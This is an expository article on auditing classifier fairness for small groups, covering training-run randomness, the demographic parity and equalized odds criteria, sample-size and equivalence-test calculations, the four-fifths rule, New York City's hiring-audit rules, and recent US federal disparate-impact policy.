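Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which the network sees its data. Two models trained on the same people can therefore have different fairness gaps. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues studied this in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), using census records for 195,665 Californians. They trained a small network 50 times to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. Every run used the same training and test data, so differences in the data could not explain the variation between runs.

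The main fairness measure was the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates between women and men. It varied widely across runs, while the F1 score, a measure of overall performance, varied much less. The variation persisted with three methods designed to reduce unfairness, and the gap was still fluctuating after training was extended from 300 passes through the data to 3,000.

The researchers fixed one random choice at a time to find the source, and recorded how the gap changed from pass to pass. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of runs.

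| Measure | Same data order, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of true and false positive gaps | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Demographic parity | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Runs trained on the data in the same order had nearly the same fairness gap at every stage, even though they started from different weights. The most recent batches had the most effect on the gap. Models with different training histories moved towards the same gap after one pass through the data in a common order.

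These correlations show where the variation comes from but not how large it is, so they can't show which criterion varies more. The instability of individual predictions gives a better clue. Women with high incomes were the smallest cell. After the model's accuracy had settled, the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other cell. The true positive rate for women is an average over this cell alone, while their selection rate also includes the more numerous women with lower incomes, whose predictions were more stable.

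Ganesh and colleagues then ordered the data so that the last batches had equal numbers of high-income and low-income women. One more training pass in this order reduced the gap about as much as established methods for improving fairness. This experiment is the closest of these to balancing batches by cell, and it suggests that such balancing can work for equalized odds in a large dataset. When they used three low-income women for each high-income woman, the gap widened while overall accuracy barely changed. A developer could make a model look fairer or less fair by reordering its training data, without changing the data itself.

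They also propose a way to measure the variation with less computation, by training one model instead of 50 and recording its gap after each pass through the training data. The distribution of gaps within one run closely matched the distribution across runs, with a maximum difference of 0.07 between the cumulative distributions. This helps developers estimate the variation, but it also makes it easy to save the version with the smallest gap, which may be small only by chance.

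Earlier studies had raised doubts about published improvements in fairness. As Ganesh and colleagues recount, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) re-examined methods for reducing bias in classifiers of clinical text and found that the improvements were not statistically significant once they accounted for randomness in training. Sellam and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Fairness varied so much between versions that they questioned the value of common remedies. Soares and colleagues (2022) found no clear relationship between a language model's size and its fairness, but found that changing the seed alone could make a large difference.

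A single run is therefore weak evidence that a method works, even on a large test set. The usual standard error reflects only which people were sampled for the test. The total uncertainty also includes the variation between training runs, which a developer can't estimate from one model.

### Comparing the criteria on the same data

All four papers apply both criteria to at least one dataset, but only *FIFA* tabulates training and test gaps for both. Its two comparisons suggest a large difference for a neural network with a rare cell and almost none for logistic regression. Each result comes from selected models, and the experiments did not vary group size alone.

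Bastian and colleagues provide more comparisons but do not report training gaps. They trained classifiers that combine many simple yes-or-no rules by weighted vote, and tested them on a random 20% of each of four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, and MEPS, a US survey of medical spending from which they predicted who would have fewer than ten medical visits. They defined the groups in two ways for each dataset. For the classifiers that always give the same person the same decision, the reported error rates are identical under every criterion, so the results appear to describe the same classifiers measured in different ways, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

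The next table shows how much the gaps varied over five runs, in percentage points.

| Dataset and groups | Positive outcomes in the smaller group | Standard deviation, selection-rate gap | Standard deviation, true positive gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 11% | 0.21 | 1.07 | 5.1 |
| Adult, race | 15% | 0.38 | 2.03 | 5.3 |
| German Credit, age | 59% | 4.27 | 3.77 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 61% | 2.98 | 5.12 | 1.7 |
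| COMPAS, gender | 64% | 1.73 | 3.14 | 1.8 |
| German Credit, gender | 65% | 1.61 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| MEPS, race | 74% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| MEPS, gender | 87% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.0 |

The true positive gap was about five times as variable as the selection-rate gap on Adult, where positive outcomes are rare. On the other datasets, where most people in the smaller group have positive outcomes, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.8. Cell size alone would produce this pattern, with a ratio of about three for Adult and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the rest. The higher ratio on Adult may be due to its low selection rate, which varies little in absolute terms. With only five runs, each standard deviation could easily be off by a third, so the smaller differences between datasets mean little.

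Noisier gaps were not always larger. The average equalized odds gap was smaller than the demographic parity gap in six of the eight comparisons. For gender in the Adult dataset, the equalized odds gap was 0.8 points and the demographic parity gap was 3.7 points. Base rates differ between the groups in all these datasets, so a classifier that predicts well tends to select the groups at different rates. The equalized odds measure used here also gives less weight to the rarer outcome.

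Bastian and colleagues' guarantees were weaker for equalized odds than for demographic parity in all eight comparisons, meaning that their upper limit on the population gap was further from the average test gap. On COMPAS with gender, the limit for equalized odds was 25.9 points and the test gap was 12.5, a distance of 13.4. For demographic parity, the limit was 24.2 and the test gap was 14.9, a distance of 9.2. On MEPS, the distances were over 30 points for both criteria, so neither guarantee was of much use.

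A small gap can also come from a poor classifier. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, the randomized classifier with the best guarantee for demographic parity had a test gap of 0.9 points but an error rate of 42.6%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong only 24% of the time and have no gap.

German Credit comes closest to the lender's situation. Its test set has 200 people, about 30 of them in the younger group, and about 12 of those 30 have bad credit. Equalized odds did not look harder to measure there, since the true positive gap was no more variable than the selection-rate gap. But the true positive gap depends only on people with good credit, about 18 in the younger group, so this comparison leaves out the 12 with bad credit. The classifier's error rate was 29.4%, barely below the 30% it would get by approving everyone. If it did approve nearly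 everyone, every rate was close to 1 in both groups, leaving little room for a gap under either criterion.

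## What an audit of a small group can establish

Suppose an auditor receives the lender's finished classifier and data on the lender's 1,060 applicants with known outcomes. The auditor did not choose the classifier and cannot change it, so sampling noise is the only source of error. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat group A's selection rate of 0.23, true positive rate of 0.75 and false positive rate of 0.10 as exact.

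### Testing for a gap

The usual tool is a significance test. The auditor assumes there is no gap and calculates how often a fair classifier would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. At the 5% level, the auditor reports a gap if that chance is below 2.5% in the observed direction. If the classifier approves 7 of group B's 12 repayers, the auditor reports no gap, because a fair classifier would approve 7 or fewer in 16% of samples. The auditor would report a gap only if the classifier approved 5 or fewer. With 12 repayers, the test can only detect gaps that disadvantage group B, because a fair classifier would approve all 12 in 3.2% of samples, which is above the 2.5% threshold.

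A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size. If group B's true positive rate is 0.10 below group A's, the test detects the gap in 8% of samples. If group B's selection rate is 0.10 lower, the corresponding test on all 60 applicants detects the gap in 47%. If the classifier rejected half of group B's repayers, a gap of 0.25 in true positive rates, the auditor would still miss the gap about 61% of the time. Failing to find a gap in a group this small is therefore very weak evidence of fairness.

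A confidence interval shows the problem by giving the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. The table assumes that group B's observed rates match group A's almost exactly. It uses Wilson intervals, which work better in small samples than intervals of plus or minus two standard errors.

| Rate | Observed in group B | 95% interval for group B | Largest gap within the interval |
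|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 14 of 60 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.12 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 12 | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.28 |
| False positive rate | 5 of 48 | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.12 |

So a sample with no visible gap is still compatible with a classifier that approves fewer than half of group B's repayers.

Briscoe and colleagues propose a test called MATCH, which finds the percentile of a small group's rate in the distribution implied by a reference group. For selection rates this is an ordinary binomial calculation: 12 approvals among 60 people would be at the 35th percentile. For true positive rates, MATCH also averages over the number of positive outcomes the group might have had:

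P(rate ≤ observed) = Σ P(cell has k people) × P(rate ≤ observed, given k people)

With group A as the reference, 7 approvals among 12 repayers falls at the 11th percentile when averaged over possible cell sizes, compared with the 16th for a cell of exactly 12. The auditor already knows that the cell has 12 people, so it's hard to see why cells of 20, where the same approval rate would be more surprising, should affect the answer. The average also relies on the reference group's base rate, which may be wrong for the small group.

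Briscoe and colleagues suggest a beta distribution as a faster approximation, but they don't say clearly which group's counts it uses. If it uses group B's own counts, any observed rate falls near the 50th percentile. If it uses group A's, it ignores the noise in group B, and a rate of 0.58 looks almost impossible. The exact sum avoids both problems and is fast enough for small groups, but it treats the reference rates as known, which Briscoe and colleagues list as something to improve.

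### How many people a test needs

Auditors often plan for 80% power at the 5% level. If group A's rate p is known, the number of people who must count towards group B's rate is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/gap²

For a gap of 0.10, this gives 139 people for the selection rate and 147 repayers for the true positive rate. The two numbers are close, but at a base rate of 20% the lender needs about 735 people in group B to get 147 repayers. (The formula uses the variance at group A's rate. Allowing for group B's different rate changes the 139 to between 123 and 149, and the 147 to between 132 and 156, depending on the direction of the gap.)

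Equalized odds also requires two tests, one for each rate. If the auditor runs each at the 5% level, a fair classifier has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least one. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, runs each test at 2.5%. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.24, and the requirement for the true positive rate to 178 repayers, or about 891 people. Testing the false positive rate requires only about 107 people, so the correction matters much less than the shortage of repayers.

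These figures are too low for the lender because group A's rates are also estimates. With 1,000 people in group A, comparing overall selection rates requires 161 people in group B instead of 139. Comparing selection rates among repayers requires many more, because group A has only 200 repayers and their sampling noise accounts for most of the error the test can tolerate. Group B would need about 557 repayers, or nearly 2,800 people, before any correction for running two tests. Collecting more data on group A hardly helps when group B has 12 repayers, but it becomes worthwhile once group B has a hundred or more.

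### Showing that a gap is small

An auditor using a significance test assumes that the classifier is fair unless the data show otherwise, so a lender with little data usually passes. In an equivalence test, the auditor instead assumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and certifies the classifier only if the sample rules this out. In practice, the auditor runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a gap in each direction. The classifier passes if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance.

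With a tolerance of 0.10, the auditor has to rule out true positive rates of 0.65 and 0.85 in group B. Ruling out 0.65 requires at least 11 approvals among the 12 repayers, while ruling out 0.85 requires at most seven. No result meets both conditions, so the lender fails the audit whatever its classifier decides. For the selection rate, the only passing result is 13 approvals among 60, which a fair classifier produces in only 12% of samples.

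The next table gives the approximate size of group B for each kind of test at 80% power, again with group A's rates known.

| Rate | To detect a gap of 0.10 | To detect it, with the correction for two tests | To show the gap is below 0.10, if it is really zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 139 | not needed | 152 |
| True positive rate | 735 | 891 | 803 |
| False positive rate | 88 | 107 | 96 |

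The last column needs no correction for the two tests that equalized odds requires. The auditor certifies the classifier only if both rates pass, and a classifier that violates the requirement on either rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that rate.

The last column also assumes a perfectly fair classifier. A classifier with a true gap of 0.05 is within the tolerance but harder to distinguish from one at the limit, so certifying it takes about 440 people for the selection rate and 2,320 for the true positive rate.

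An auditor can test the same data for a gap and for equivalence, but for group B the auditor probably can't show either that a gap exists or that it is small. Group B then bears the risk if the rule requires evidence of a gap, and the lender bears it if the rule requires evidence of equivalence.

### Guarantees that hold for any rates

The calculations so far use group A's actual rates or a normal approximation, but Woodworth and colleagues offer a test whose guarantee requires neither. The auditor chooses a gap α worth detecting and flags the classifier if the equalized odds gap in the sample exceeds α/2. The test is reliable once the sample meets the earlier condition, n > 16·ln(32/δ)/(α²q), but only for classifiers whose true gap is either zero or at least α.

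For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires the 913,000 applicants calculated earlier, including about 10,300 repayers in group B. An estimate based on ordinary standard errors is about 300 repayers. The condition requires more because its guarantee has to cover the noisiest possible rates, all four cells at once, and random variation in the cells' sizes. Even for a gap close to 1, the largest possible, it would require an expected 103 repayers in the smallest cell.

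An auditor could still run the test on the lender's sample, but a flag would hardly help distinguish a fair classifier from an unfair one. With α = 0.10, the test flags the lender's fair classifier in about 80% of samples, because chance alone usually produces a gap above 0.05. It flags a classifier with a true positive gap of 0.25 in about 96% of samples.

A recent result for demographic parity concerns a harder task. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an owner who plans to replace a model after the audit. The auditor has to estimate the current model's selection-rate gap and find a replacement with the same gap. If the owner offers K possible replacements, a sufficient sample to do this to within ε is of the order of

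18·ln(8K/δ)/ε²

The analysis counts the minimum sample for each group separately, so it does not depend on the groups' shares. With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, and using the constant as stated, the formula gives about 9,100 people for one candidate model and 21,600 for a thousand. For infinite families of models, the bound uses the total sample and grows when the groups are unequal. Under this bound, the lender, with 5.7% of its applicants in group B, would need 4.7 times as many people as a lender with equal groups.

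These are worst-case figures too. In experiments with 1,000 labelled people, the estimation error was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on a dataset of students' grades. Both exceed the upper limit of 0.005 stated in the text. The labels here are the model's own decisions, so the auditor does not need outcomes. Ajarra and Basu do not cover equalized odds. Applying the same argument to it would require counting repayers instead of group members.

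### How US rules treat small numbers

The best-known official test for group differences in the United States is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A difference that exceeds this threshold may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

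Suppose an employer's hiring tool has the same selection rates as the lender's classifier. Four-fifths of group A's rate of 0.23 is 0.184, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule if it selects 11 or fewer of group B's 60 applicants. A tool with equal true selection rates does this in 24% of samples. In another 13%, group A's rate falls below four-fifths of group B's. The rule also misses real differences. If the tool's true selection rate for group B were 0.17, or 74% of group A's, it would still pass about a third of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found both kinds of error to be common across a range of true rates.

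The small-numbers provision prevents most of the false alarms. At the 5% level, the difference is significant only if the tool selects 7 or fewer people from group B. If it selects 8 to 11, the rate is still below four-fifths, but the employer can argue that the numbers are too small. The employer can make the same argument when the difference is real, so the provision also causes some real differences to be missed.

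Discrimination claims can fail when they rest on small numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development summarizes a 1992 state ruling that rejected a disparate-impact claim about two promotion postings because the numbers were too small to support a confident conclusion. In a 1993 age discrimination case, seven years of hiring data for one custodial job were also insufficient.

Watkins and Chen (2024) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that AI researchers have mistaken the rule for the whole of disparate impact law, when it is only one part. A US employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Passing or failing the four-fifths calculation therefore does not settle whether a tool is lawful.

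New York City's 2023 rules on automated hiring tools require an independent auditor to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. The auditor may leave a category out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

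A category's share of applicants is a poor guide to how reliable its measured selection rate is. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 1,900 people (1.9%), although its selection rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. In an audit of 200 applicants, a category of five people (2.5%) would be above the threshold for exclusion.

Both rules are closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds because they concern selection rates or scores, not error rates. An employer can therefore comply without knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Applying New York's threshold to each combination of group and outcome would exclude more people. Group B makes up 5.7% of the lender's applicants and would stay in the audit, but its repayers make up only 1.1% and could be excluded.

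### Federal policy since April 2025

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that formally treat everyone alike but disadvantage one group. The change began in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) describes the order as an instruction to reconsider investigations based on disparate-impact claims. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes.

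The most direct challenge to the four-fifths rule is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9. It addresses Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who face liability for unequal results alone will make decisions based on race to avoid it. The Office reads the law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, the person suing must show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. Statistics can still serve as evidence of intent.

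The National Women's Law Center (2026) objects that this encourages employers to ignore the harm their policies cause and leaves workers no way to question whether those policies are justified. It says the threat of liability makes employers examine their selection criteria more rigorously.

The opinion describes the Guidelines as "still in effect today". National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to issue a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office has already removed references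 to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal Title VII. The National Law Review notes that the law's disparate-impact provisions remain in force and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use them. The EEOC says its action would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. A separate proposal could matter more for auditors, because it would end the requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an auditor could not check either fairness criterion, even for a large group.

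### Excluding or merging small groups

New York's 2% threshold is one answer to a dispute about whether audits should report on very small groups. Those who favor excluding these groups argue that their figures are mostly noise, so an audit that compares the highest and lowest rates will often single out a small group by chance. An employer might then change a fair tool, or readers might learn to ignore the audit's warnings.

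The case against excluding small groups from an audit is that it leaves people unexamined because there are few of them, regardless of how the classifier treats them. Woodworth and colleagues point out that setting a tolerance on the rates within each cell gives developers a reason to collect enough data on minority groups. Developers have less reason to do so if they can exclude any group with fewer samples than some threshold.

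The objection to noisy figures applies most strongly to rates published without any indication of their uncertainty. An auditor who publishes "7 of 12, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.81" gives readers the evidence without implying that it is conclusive. Auditors can also change the method instead of dropping the group. In an example with 15 employees, the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls' *Measuring Pay Equity* replaces regression with a comparison of how many men and women earn more than the median. It recommends Fisher's exact test, which does not depend on a large-sample approximation. The test is valid for 15 people, but it will detect only very large differences.

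Merging small groups gives the auditor more people for estimating each rate, but it can make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the classifier approves half of group B's repayers, and the auditor merges group B with a group C of the same size and base rate. If the classifier approves more than half of group C's repayers, the merged group's approval rate among repayers will be higher than group B's.

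| True positive rate in group C | Merged rate | Gap from group A | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Merging groups helps only if the classifier treats them similarly, which the auditor doesn't know. If only one of several equally sized groups is disadvantaged, merging it with k − 1 others divides the gap by k but the standard error by only √k. Smoothing towards other groups, as Briscoe and colleagues do, relies on the same assumption to a lesser degree.

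An auditor can avoid that bet by pooling the group's data across years. If 60 people from group B apply each year and 12 of them would repay, the running total reaches 139 applicants in the third year and 147 repayers in the thirteenth. By then the lender will probably have replaced the classifier several times. The auditor could run each new classifier on the old applicants. This works only if the lender kept their records and knows their outcomes, and if people who applied a decade ago still resemble current applicants.
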